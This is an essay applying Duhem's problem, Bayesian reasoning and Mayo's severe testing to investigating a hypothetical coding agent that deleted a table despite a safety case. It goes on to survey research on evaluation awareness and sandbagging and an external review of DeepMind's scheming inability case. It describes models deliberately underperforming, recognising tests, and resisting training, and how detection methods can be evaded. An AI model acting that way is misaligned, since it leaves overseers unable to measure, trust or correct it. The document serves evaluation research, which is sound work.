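*Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) describes a circuit that should add two numbers but gives 36 for 21 + 19. A program finds three parts that could each explain the error. Davis then tries 1 + 19. The circuit gives 4, and the program finds two parts that could explain that, neither of them among the first three. So no single part explains both errors. The actual fault is a bridge, an accidental connection between two neighbouring pins. Every part works, but the circuit no longer matches its diagram, which the program's analysis relied on.

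Suppose further checks convince everyone that C3, C6 and C7 are true and that 100 replays were enough. These claims form a conflict set, so they can't all be true. An investigator can infer that either one of the checks was wrong or the argument relied on an assumption that nobody had listed. For example, an administrator may have left an access route open by mistake on the day of the incident and closed it afterwards. If the engineers copied the repaired settings into their replica, the older system had no way in. The clean replays are then no evidence about C1, which may be the false claim after all, since the agent needed no special ability to use an open route.

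An unwritten premise can also mislead an investigator without causing a visible contradiction. For example, an engineer might have deleted the table while logged in under the agent's account. The replay would again come out clean, and the method would lead the investigator to C3, C6 and C7, although all seven claims may be true. Everyone had agreed on the record of the incident, but "the agent did it" was still a premise, and an investigator who wrote it down would have found it in both conflict sets.

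Duhem warned against a related mistake, treating the last remaining hypothesis as proven. François Arago had proposed to settle whether light was a body or a wave by comparing its speed in water and in air. Even a result that completely ruled out the idea that light was a body would not have proved that it was a wave, because nobody could be sure that those were the only two possibilities. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could equally well be an electrical disturbance. Likewise, an investigator who clears C3 and C6 has not proved that C7 is false.

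Listing every possible premise doesn't solve the problem either. Davis points out that if a program allows for every way one part of a circuit could affect another, including heat and stray electrical effects, almost every part could be at fault. If it leaves any of these out, it can't diagnose the faults they cause. He recommends starting with the simplest assumptions and dropping them one at a time, in a preset order, when they lead to a contradiction. Davis had already argued in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* (1982) that such assumptions should be explicit and easy to retract.

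The investigator of the coding agent could proceed in the same way. She would start with the seven claims and accept the replay's result, then add K, then the premise that the replica matched the production systems on the day, and then the premise that the agent made the change. Each addition lengthens the list of statements that could be false, which is a reason to add them one at a time. But the order is a matter of convenience, and if the account logs are easy to check, she should probably check them first.

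## Ranking the suspect claims by probability

After the coding agent deletes the table, and before anyone replays the task, the investigator has seven suspect claims and can't check them all at once. She has no logical reason to suspect one more than another, but she probably thinks some are more likely to be false. She would be surprised if whoever wrote the safety case had misread the records (C4), but not very surprised if the list of abilities had a gap (C1).

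Bayesian philosophers of science think that expectations like these, stated as probabilities, answer Duhem's question about where to put the blame. After observing a failure E, a person uses Bayes' theorem to turn the prior probability of a claim H into a posterior probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In the simplest cases, a failure lowers confidence most in the claims that were already doubtful. The best-known historical example shows why this often happens and when it doesn't.

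### The acceleration of the moon

Over the centuries, the moon appears to speed up slightly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated this effect from Newton's theory of gravitation, and his figure agreed with observation. Scientists regarded this as a triumph for Newton. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected figure did not agree. The same observations now counted against the theory, yet scientists treated them as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary claim that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

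The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that this apparent dogmatism was rational, and defended the argument further in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). He supposed that a typical scientist of the time gave the relevant part of Newton's theory (N) a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary claim (A) one of 0.6, and regarded them as independent. If both were true, the observed motion could not occur. If A was true and N false, the motion had some very small probability, ε. If A was false, the motion had probability 50ε, whether or not N was true.

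The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out the calculation, which comes to this:

| Combination | Prior | Probability of the observed motion | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N true, A false | 0.36 | 50ε | 18ε | 0.897 |
| N false, A true | 0.06 | ε | 0.06ε | 0.003 |
| N and A both false | 0.04 | 50ε | 2ε | 0.100 |

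The fourth column adds up to 20.06ε. Dividing each entry by this total cancels ε and gives the posterior. Confidence in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and confidence in the auxiliary claim falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The result depends mostly on the factor of 50. Dorling chose it because the serious rivals to Newton's theory could not explain a long-term speeding-up either. He guessed that a scientist of the time would have given only about 2 per cent of his confidence in rival theories to those that predicted such an effect. Giving up Newton's theory would therefore have left the observation almost as puzzling as before, whereas giving up the auxiliary claim explained it.

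Dorling then swapped the priors, so that Newton's theory started at 0.6 and the auxiliary claim at 0.9. The auxiliary claim still fell much further, to 0.067, while Newton's theory fell only to 0.56. He concluded that the hypothesis with the lowest prior does not always lose the most probability. How well the alternatives account for the observation can matter more than the priors.

The same reasoning can count against a theory. Dorling's example was Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have led people to expect, so Marx's followers could not rescue the theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption. The company with the coding agent is closer to their position than to the Newtonians'. It believes that the model lacks the listed abilities. The obvious rival belief is that the model has them, which would make an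 unauthorised change much easier to explain.

### How much the refutation contributes

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, proposed a different Bayesian treatment in 2001. A failed prediction can affect a hypothesis in two ways. It refutes the conjunction of the hypothesis and its auxiliary claims, and it may also support or embarrass rival hypotheses. Strevens thought that Duhem's problem concerned the first effect, so he calculated what happens to a hypothesis when a person learns only that the conjunction is false:

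P(N | N and A are not both true) = P(N) × (1 − P(A | N)) / (1 − P(N) × P(A | N))

With Dorling's original priors, Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.78 and the auxiliary claim from 0.6 to 0.13. Swapping the priors swaps the results, and Newton's theory falls from 0.6 to 0.13. So when the two claims are independent, the more doubtful one always loses more. Everything else in Dorling's figures depends on how well rival theories would have explained the moon's motion.

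Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this treatment relies on a much stronger idealisation than it appears to. The formula gives a person's actual posterior only if the failure affects the hypothesis solely by refuting the conjunction, and real observations usually carry more information than that. Strevens replied that they had misread him, and that he had meant to isolate one part of the effect, not to describe all of it.

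If Strevens is right about his intention, his formula is sound but addresses a narrower question than what to believe after a failure. With the swapped priors, it gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.13, while the full calculation gives 0.56. An investigator needs the full calculation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper that compares the two treatments, also prefers Dorling's.

### Probabilities for the seven claims

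Suppose that before deployment, a reviewer of the coding agent's safety case writes down how likely she thinks each claim is to be false. To keep the arithmetic simple, she assumes that the claims are independent, that there will be no incident if all seven are true, and that an incident is equally likely whichever of them are false. The last assumption is the idealisation that Fitelson and Waterman questioned.

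Her probability that all seven claims are true is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 0.653, so the probability that at least one is false is 0.347. After the incident, she divides her prior probability that each claim is false by 0.347. For C2, the claim that the tasks would reveal any listed ability, the result is 0.15 / 0.347 = 0.43.

A second reviewer agrees with her about six of the claims but is much more worried that the model held back during testing. He puts the probability that C3 is false at 0.30 instead of 0.05, so he divides by 0.519.

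| Claim | Doubt before the incident | First reviewer, after | Second reviewer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. The list of abilities covers every route | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| C2. The tasks would reveal any listed ability | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| C3. The model tried | 0.05 (second reviewer: 0.30) | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| C4. The records show 0 of 200 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C5. The scoring was right | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
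| C6. The deployed system is the tested one | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| C7. Abilities will not grow | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The posteriors in each column add up to more than 1 because several claims can be false at once.

After the same incident, the two reviewers disagree about which claim is most likely to be false, with her choosing C2 and him C3. They also give C2 different probabilities of being false, 0.43 for her and 0.29 for him, although they doubted it equally beforehand. Because he is more suspicious of C3, he attributes more of the incident to it and less to the other claims. They still agree that C2 is one and a half times as likely to be false as C1, so a report to the company could state that comparison without first settling the argument about C3.

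Under these assumptions, the incident multiplies a reviewer's doubt about each claim by the same number, so the ranking of the suspect claims doesn't change. She has reason to doubt all of them more, but she has learned nothing about which one is to blame.

The order can change if some errors are more likely than others to cause an incident. Suppose a gap in the list of abilities would have a 0.5 chance of causing one in the six months, each of the other errors would have a 0.1 chance, and the errors act independently. The first reviewer's probability that C1 is false then rises to 0.65, and C2 drops to second place at 0.30. Dorling's point about alternatives applies here too, since a claim deserves more blame if its being false would have made this failure likely.

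A single figure also doesn't show how much the assessor knows. An assessor may put the doubt about C5 at 0.02 after rescoring a large sample of tasks, and put the doubt about C1 at 0.10 because it sounds about right. If any figure from 0.02 to 0.40 would have seemed equally reasonable for C1, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.71, and an investigator who reports only 0.29 gives a false impression of precision.

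### Recording doubts before anything fails

Dorling had to guess how nineteenth-century scientists would have bet. He also had to imagine how probable the moon's motion would have seemed to someone who did not yet know about it, which Mayo considers difficult. Investigators of a safety case face the same difficulty if they ask for everyone's priors after an incident. Even if both groups are honest, the people who wrote the 200 tasks may recall having been uneasy about the deployed version, and the people who deployed it may recall doubts about the tasks.

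People tend to protect their central beliefs by blaming auxiliary ones. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat this as a flaw in reasoning, but he explains it with the Bayesian framework of Dorling and Strevens and points out that it can lead to discoveries. Astronomers who trusted Newton's theory attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and found Neptune. When a company blames a minor claim, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the company is being reasonable. A record of how much the company trusted each claim beforehand would help the outsider decide.

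A company can get such a record with little effort by asking its assessors for their doubts when they sign the case. They should give a probability range for each claim, with a reason, and estimate how likely an incident would be if the claim were false. They should work separately, so that the company learns of any disagreement like the one about C3 before the agent starts work.

AI safety researchers seldom write their doubts down in this form. In a pilot study of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine. But in a separate audit of eight papers, structured lists of uncertainties and numerical statements of remaining risk scored close to zero. Both samples are small, and Navaie coded the pilot alone. The samples also consist of research papers, so they are only indirect evidence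 about companies' safety cases.

### Errors with a common cause

The ranking above treats the claims as independent, which can badly mislead an investigator once she starts finding errors. Suppose one small team wrote both the list of abilities and the 200 tasks. There is a 0.08 chance that the team misunderstood how an agent might get around the company's controls, which would make both C1 and C2 false. Considered separately, C1 still has a 0.10 chance of being false and C2 a 0.15 chance.

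| | If C1 and C2 are independent | If they share a cause of error |
|---|---|---|
| C1 false, after the incident | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| C2 false, after the incident | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Both false, after the incident | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| C1 false, once a check has shown that C2 is false | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The first two rows hardly differ, and the order of the suspects is the same. The last row matters most. If the claims are independent, finding that C2 is false fully explains the incident, so the doubt about C1 returns to its original 0.10 and an investigator could reasonably stop there. If the claims share a cause of error, the same finding raises the doubt about C1 to its highest level, and a company that only replaces the tasks has a better than even chance of keeping a faulty list.

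The remedy is to write the shared cause into the case as a claim, which here would be that the team understood how an agent could get round the controls. The investigator can then rank it with the others. She should also look for causes that don't appear in anyone's argument, such as a deadline that made every team rush in the same month.

### Mayo's objection

Mayo denies that any of this solves Duhem's problem. Given a historical case in which scientists blamed an auxiliary claim, a Bayesian can find probabilities that make their decision rational. She calls this a homework problem and notes that anyone can do it in reverse. Swapping all the probabilities assigned to the auxiliary claim and Newton's theory shifts the blame to the theory. The calculation doesn't show which set of numbers to use, so the original question becomes how to justify the numbers.

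Swapping the priors, as Dorling did, addresses only part of this objection. His conclusion about the moon stays the same even after a large change in how much a scientist trusted each claim beforehand. However, Mayo also swaps the probabilities of the observation, including the factor of 50, and these decide the result. Dorling supported that factor with an argument about what rival theories implied, which others can examine, but he was still guessing how much confidence scientists placed in those rivals.

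She also objects to the prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory, because it leaves only 0.1 for all other theories, including those nobody had thought of. The calculation for the coding agent is open to a similar complaint, because it divides all the blame among seven written claims and gives none to unwritten premises, such as the premise that the agent itself deleted the table.

Mayo's main objection is that the calculation blames the auxiliary claim without adequate grounds. At the start of Dorling's example, the scientist has only modest evidence for that claim. Mayo thinks this justifies saying that nobody had ruled out an error there, so the moon's motion did not discredit Newton. She doesn't think it justifies near certainty that the claim was false, yet the calculation lowers its probability to 0.003. In her view, scientists needed positive evidence that tidal friction was producing the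 effect before they could blame it.

A later article, *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo 1997), objects that Bayesians divide a single "probability pie", in which the size of one slice depends on the size of the others. The two reviewers' disagreement about C2 is an example. A doctor can test a patient for strep throat without first estimating the probability of every other cause of a sore throat. Mayo wants investigators to test each suspect in the same way, with a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have given a different result if the claim it supports were false. She observes that when scientists argued in 1919 over whether a distorted mirror had spoiled some eclipse photographs, nobody cared how strongly Arthur Eddington believed Einstein's theory, and they wanted to see his analysis of the mirror.

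Bayesians can reply that they describe how a reasonable person's beliefs should change, given her starting beliefs, and never promised to find the error by reasoning alone. Mayo credits Dorling with admitting that his solution depends on accepting this view of rationality. Two people who start with different beliefs may then reasonably blame different claims until further evidence leads them to agree.

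They can also argue that nobody can interpret a test without priors, just as a doctor can't interpret a positive result without knowing how common the disease is. Suppose a test for whether the model held back is positive for 90 per cent of models that did and 10 per cent of models that didn't. The first reviewer, who put the probability that C3 is false at 0.14 after the incident, should raise it to 0.60 if the result is positive. She would still have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong if she announced that C3 is false. The second reviewer would put his probability above 0.9 after the same result.

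This reply is right about how to read a test, but the first ranking still isn't a finding, because nothing about the incident favoured C2 over C1 in the simple calculation. Blaming C2 would only repeat what the reviewer thought before the agent was deployed. Mayo's demand for separate evidence is the better rule for assigning blame. It doesn't depend on her view of probability, because *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) reaches a similar position from Popper's philosophy. The paper argues that auxiliary claims can have their own degree of corroboration, Popper's term for how well a claim has stood up to attempts to refute it, and that this guides scientists just as well as the Bayesian method does.

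The probabilities are more useful for deciding where to look first, especially when the investigator also considers how long each check would take. The first reviewer suspects C2 most, but testing it may take weeks. C4 has only a 0.01 probability of being false, but she can settle it in an hour, so she may as well begin there.

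## Designing tests that tell the suspect claims apart

Reading the records would settle C4 in an hour, but resolving the two reviewers' disagreement about C3, the claim that the model tried, requires a specially designed test. Running the 200 proxy tasks again would be useless, because a model that held back the first time would probably score zero again, and so would a model that lacks the abilities. A useful test could produce a result that is likely if one suspect claim is false and unlikely otherwise.

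Suppose the testers train a copy of the model on similar tasks and then give it the 200 tasks again. They estimate that the probability of a higher score is 0.8 if the model held back the first time, and 0.1 if it tried, since the training might still teach it something new.

| Probability that C3 is false | After the incident | If the score rises | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
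| Second reviewer | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

A rise multiplies each reviewer's odds that C3 is false by eight (0.8 / 0.1). Without a rise, those odds fall by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2). A rise would also lower the first reviewer's doubt about C2 from 0.43 to 0.29, because holding back would explain the incident without any fault in the tasks. C3 would then replace C2 as her main suspect.

The test brings in premises of its own:

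- training would usually overcome deliberate failure;
- training would seldom teach a model an ability it lacked;
- the tasks can reveal the abilities (C2), and the scoring is right (C5);
- the copy is the model that the testers originally examined.

The second premise matters most if the score rises. If a model that had tried would show a rise with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, a rise would take the first reviewer only to 0.25 and the second to 0.73. Testers can estimate this probability by training models they know are honest. To estimate the 0.8 probability of a rise in a model that held back, they need models they know held back, which somebody usually has to build.

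### How an auxiliary claim gains its own support

The philosopher Clark Glymour proposed in 1980 that scientists can use one part of a theory to test another, which he called bootstrapping. Jan Żytkow's *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* gives Glymour's definition of confirmation as a relation between evidence, a hypothesis and a theory. The scientist combines the evidence with claims from the theory to work out whether the hypothesis holds in a particular case. The evidence confirms the hypothesis only if different evidence, combined with the same claims, could have contradicted it.

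For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, for example, pressure times volume equals a constant, k, times temperature. A physicist who measures 100 kilopascals, 3 litres and 300 kelvin can use this law to calculate that k is 1. The law then predicts 360 kelvin at 120 kilopascals and the same volume. Although this test uses the law itself to calculate k, a reading of 330 kelvin would still count against the law.

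The claims about the coding agent can support one another in a similar way. Scoring by hand tests C5 without relying on C2. Once C5 is established, testers can use another model's scores to check C2. When both claims are better supported, the training test gives stronger evidence about C3.

The main objection to bootstrapping is that it lets irrelevant evidence count. David Christensen's *Glymour on evidential relevance* (1983) argues that Glymour's condition allows this in clear cases. Suppose a theory says that all ravens are black and that all ravens have souls. It follows that a raven has a soul if and only if it is black. Someone who sees a black raven can then calculate that it has a soul, and count it as evidence that ravens have souls. The calculation meets Glymour's requirement because a white raven would have counted against the claim.

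Glymour revised his account, but Christensen argued in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping* (1990) that the revision failed completely and that any similar one would too. *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) replies that a further condition, inspired by Glymour's remarks on the variety of evidence, avoids the counterexamples. The raven example is a useful warning either way. A company could claim in its safety case that a model is harmless if and only if it fails the company's tests, and every failed test would then seem to show that it is harmless. A reviewer should ask what evidence supports the connecting claim by itself.

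Mayo's account of severe testing addresses this more directly, because it considers how often a procedure would support a false claim. In the training test, a rise means that "the model held back" has passed a fairly severe test, since a model that had tried would produce a rise only one time in ten. If there is no rise, "the model tried" has passed a less severe test, since a model that had held back would produce no rise one time in five.

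After the 1919 eclipse, physicists who wanted to save Newton's theory proposed other reasons why starlight had bent near the sun. One was that air cooled by the moon's shadow had acted as a lens. Critics answered that this effect was far too small, and that a large enough one would have required a temperature drop nobody had observed. Mayo notes that physicists took about three years to settle such disputes.

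Mayo recommends giving a suspected cause every chance to produce the effect. If the effect still doesn't appear, that cause was not responsible. People who still blame it can always invent a reason for the missing effect, but she expects them to show that the reason is reliable before anyone accepts it.

Many Bayesians object that severity depends on results that never occurred. They accept the Likelihood Principle, which says that evidence bears on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis made the actual observation. Suppose one tester plans a single training run and sees no rise. Another plans to keep changing the training until a run shows no rise, and gets one on the first try. Under the Likelihood Principle, their evidence is equally good. Mayo would trust the second tester less, because that plan would almost always have produced a reassuring result.

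Mayo's view seems more useful to an outsider auditing a company that chooses its own tests. But a Bayesian would also want to see every run, since a company that reports only the last of ten has withheld relevant evidence.

### Changing one component at a time

Rescoring saved transcripts changes only the scoring, so it bears on C5 and leaves the model's conduct alone. The same idea can separate C6 (the deployed system is the tested one) from C7 (abilities will not grow). Suppose an engineer has compared the model files and found a small difference, but can't tell whether it matters. The investigator has the engineers replay the job that ended with the deleted table, 100 times for each combination of version and memory. They might see this:

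| Unauthorised changes in 100 runs | Empty memory | Memory from the fourth month |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version | 0 | 0 |
| Deployed version | 0 | 9 |

An engineer who started from the tested version with an empty memory and changed only the version or only the memory would have seen no failure. The agent failed only when both changed, so C6 and C7 are both false. Testing every combination catches such interactions, but each extra component doubles the number of combinations, to 1,024 for ten components.

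In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design like this to check a measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. Six models each produced transcripts of real use, and all six then judged whether each transcript came from a test. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the scores, when ideally it would have accounted for none. All six judges found the same model's transcripts the most like real use. A study that mixed transcripts from different models could therefore rank the judges wrongly.

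Repeating a test may separate the suspect claims less well than expected. If a second training run were independent of the first, a second rise would increase the first reviewer's probability from 0.57 to 0.92. But if the first run taught the model the ability, the second probably would too. She would learn more from an unrelated method, such as analyzing which questions the model gets wrong, because it relies on different premises.

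### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a circuit or a gas, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

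This method assumes that a model answers honestly when asked whether it is looking at a test. Li and colleagues say that neither their own work nor earlier studies have tested this assumption. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the related problem that the question itself may alert the model to a test.

Instead of questioning the model, researchers can use linear probes, simple classifiers that read its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on the same measure at the best layer. However, a model's internal activity can reflect the difference without affecting its behavior, and C3 is about how the model acted.

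A researcher can find out whether a model's belief about being tested changes its behaviour by keeping the task fixed and varying only that belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to show its awareness by producing a marker. The model produced the marker more often when told that the scenario was an evaluation, and almost never when told that it was not.

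*Propensities Please* (2026) applies this design to underperformance. The model answers harmless questions, sometimes with a note saying they belong to a test of dangerous abilities. Its instructions give it a reason to do badly on such tests and tell it to hide this. A consistently lower score with the note can't come from a lack of ability, because the questions are the same. The design can therefore show that a model is willing to underperform when given a reason, but not that it held back on an earlier test, such as the company's 200 tasks.

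Models' awareness of being tested also takes different forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied the written reasoning of the model Qwen3-32B. The model treated some requests as tests of its skill and others as tests of its safety limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it saw a test of skill. A method that reduces mentions of testing overall might not reduce the safety-related ones.

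Some researchers use steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it works, to try to remove its awareness of being tested. This could help test C3, because a model that no longer suspects a test has no reason to hold back. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that steering may also act directly on the model's safety behaviour. If awareness and behaviour change together, the tester can't tell whether one caused the other.

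Random alterations of equal strength are a useful comparison for the intended one. In *SteerCheck* (2026), alterations almost unrelated to the intended one still produced 26.5 per cent of its effect on average. Without this comparison, a tester would attribute too much of the effect to the intended alteration.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

The most demanding trial of detection methods so far is a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the two underperforming models.

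In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, flagged all three harmless models, and recommended deploying only one model, which was underperforming. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Prompting raised the scores of some harmless models more than it raised the score of the model they recommended.

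Linear probes for deception did better and correctly pointed to the model the auditors had cleared. But the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on their results, partly because harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on a correct demonstration. They caught the model they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but stopped suspecting the other underperformer, so they finished with two out of five. They ran out of time to train that model on the kind of task where it underperformed. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised its score on that kind of task by about 35 percentage points, while training it on other kinds had almost no effect.

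In the game, training on a demonstration of the right task brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, which supports one premise of the company's training test. But one harmless model also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. One underperformer gained about 35 points, although the hidden trigger showed that it had been holding back only about 13. A rise can therefore combine recovered ability with new learning, and a probability of 0.1 for a rise in an honest model may be too low for some tasks.

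Taylor and colleagues warn that models built to underperform may be easier to restore than models that choose to, and that error rates can't be reliably estimated from a handful of models. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also notes that training on correct examples brings out hidden ability when testers have access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training by trial and reward is less dependable. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models built to resist this training could do so on selected tasks while still performing well on others.

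Other researchers have looked for signs of underperformance in the answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a test that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as by guessing, so a much worse score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Cacioli told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options each, in four subjects. Guessing would score 10 per cent, and no model scored significantly below that in any subject. Two models largely ignored the instruction, while the third favoured options in the middle of the list. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the first two scored as low as 2.4 and 3 per cent. They could therefore avoid correct answers, but the instruction to underperform had not made them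 do so. A score far below chance would still be strong evidence that a model was avoiding correct answers, but an ordinary low score is little evidence either way.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports better results from two statistical checks. The first detects suspicious patterns of answers, such as missing easy questions while solving hard ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it flagged at least 90 per cent of runs in which a model underperformed selectively, but only 35 per cent of runs in which it underperformed on everything. The second compares a model's current ability with its past record, and flagged 84 per cent of the runs with general underperformance. Together, the checks detected 94 to 97 per cent of runs with either kind of underperformance.

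These two checks came closest to separating the two explanations, but the researchers had told the models to underperform, and a model that chose to do so might be more careful. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated model could in principle imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers that testers would expect from an honest model.

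Asking a model whether it is deliberately underperforming is unreliable even when it isn't doing so. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models that had not been trained to sandbag. One gave falsely incriminating answers to three questions and another to six, although three others made no mistakes.

### Where the checking stops

Each of these tests rests on premises that someone could doubt, and testing those premises introduces more. The chain of premises is short for C5 and C6, because two people can score an output by hand and an engineer can compare two files, with few premises that anyone in the company would dispute. The methods for testing C3 tend to depend on another assumption about the model's conduct or inner workings.

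| Method | What it assumes about the model |
|---|---|
| Ask it | It answers honestly. |
| Compare its score with past scores | It tried in the earlier tests. |
| Train it on correct examples | It does not resist the training. |
| Read its internal activity | Real underperformance looks like the examples used to build the probe. |

No method in the table escapes this problem, but the methods rely on different assumptions. A model that held back would have to defeat several of them at once to go unnoticed, so agreement between methods is stronger evidence than repeated success with one. Evaluators are still in a weaker position than the physicists in 1919, who could check the temperature during the eclipse without having to account for deliberate deception.

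Mayo's rule about the burden of proof helps stop the regress. A critic who says that the model resisted training should show that a model can resist that kind of training. *Exploration Hacking* shows this for reinforcement learning, so a company that relied on it would have to take the doubt seriously. If the company trained on correct examples instead, the critic would need separate evidence.

The company may not need to know why a score rose. If the model can get round the access controls after a single demonstration, the ability is easy to obtain, whether the model had been hiding it or had just learned it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training in the short term to remove possible underperformance before measuring ability, although it is an imperfect way to detect underperformance.

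If the score doesn't rise, the first reviewer's doubt about C3 falls to 0.04, and she could reasonably turn to another claim. The second reviewer's doubt is then 0.23, so he has good reason to ask for an unrelated test. A negative result of equal weight from that test would lower his doubt to 0.06.

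## Worked example: the external review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

Few AI developers have published a safety case detailed enough for outsiders to check claim by claim. Google DeepMind did so in May 2025, when Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Like the case for the coding agent, this is an inability argument. No known incident has contradicted it, but outside reviewers spent three months looking for faults in it and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

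### The argument in 14 claims

DeepMind first argued that an AI system with harmful aims would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Stealth here means the ability to act without its overseers noticing. DeepMind then argued, based on its tests, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The labels that the reviewers attached to the argument imply 14 claims.

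| No. | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model could not cause severe harm, even if it had harmful aims. | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| 1.1 | Severe harm requires both abilities. | 1.1.1 and 1.1.2 |
| 1.1.1 | It requires top human-level stealth. | 1.1.1.1 to 1.1.1.3 |
| 1.1.1.1 | AI systems resemble humans in the ways that matter for oversight. | Nothing stated |
| 1.1.1.2 | Humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. | A label, "threat modelling and examples", with neither supplied |
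| 1.1.1.3 | Oversight of AI systems is at least as strong as oversight of humans. | Nothing stated |
| 1.1.2 | Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. | Cited opinion |
| 1.2 | The model lacks at least one of the two abilities. | 1.2.1 or 1.2.2 |
| 1.2.1 | It lacks top human-level stealth. | 1.2.1.1 and 1.2.1.2 |
| 1.2.1.1 | The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires. | A warrant about proxies |
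| 1.2.1.2 | The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests. | Measurement |
| 1.2.2 | It lacks sufficient situational awareness. | 1.2.2.1 and 1.2.2.2 |
| 1.2.2.1 | A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness. | A warrant about proxies |
| 1.2.2.2 | The model fails the awareness tests. | Measurement |

One can infer the content of 1.1.1.1 and 1.1.1.3 from the objections that the reviewers filed under them.

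Six of the 14 claims are meant to follow from the claims below them, and the other eight are premises. Two of the premises report measurements, two are warrants that connect proxy tasks to the real ability, and one rests on cited opinion. The other three are supported only by a comparison with human employees. DeepMind ran 16 tests of the model's abilities, five for stealth and 11 for situational awareness. None of them tests whether severe harm requires those abilities.

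The support for 1.1.2 is weaker than its label, "expert consensus", suggests. The reviewers read the two works DeepMind cited for it. In a 2022 report, Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not say how much. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point in their paper, but they also describe ways an AI system could go wrong without any situational awareness, and DeepMind left these out.

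### Six reviewers and four person-months

The six reviewers each worked about a day a week, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield co-authored the review. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which explained what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

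The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write a case for their own product. Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail, and it was clear to all the reviewers that the case was incomplete. Those who knew most about AI and safety engineering found the most problems. The team says it might have rejected the case at this stage and asked for the missing material if it had been in closer contact with DeepMind.

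Two members then each examined one branch of the argument element by element and criticised the other's work. The review lists 20 defeaters, each filed under a numbered claim. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including the possibility that an AI system could act too fast for human overseers and that commercial pressure could weaken oversight. It had also described its pass thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". But it had not estimated how much any of these doubts mattered or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

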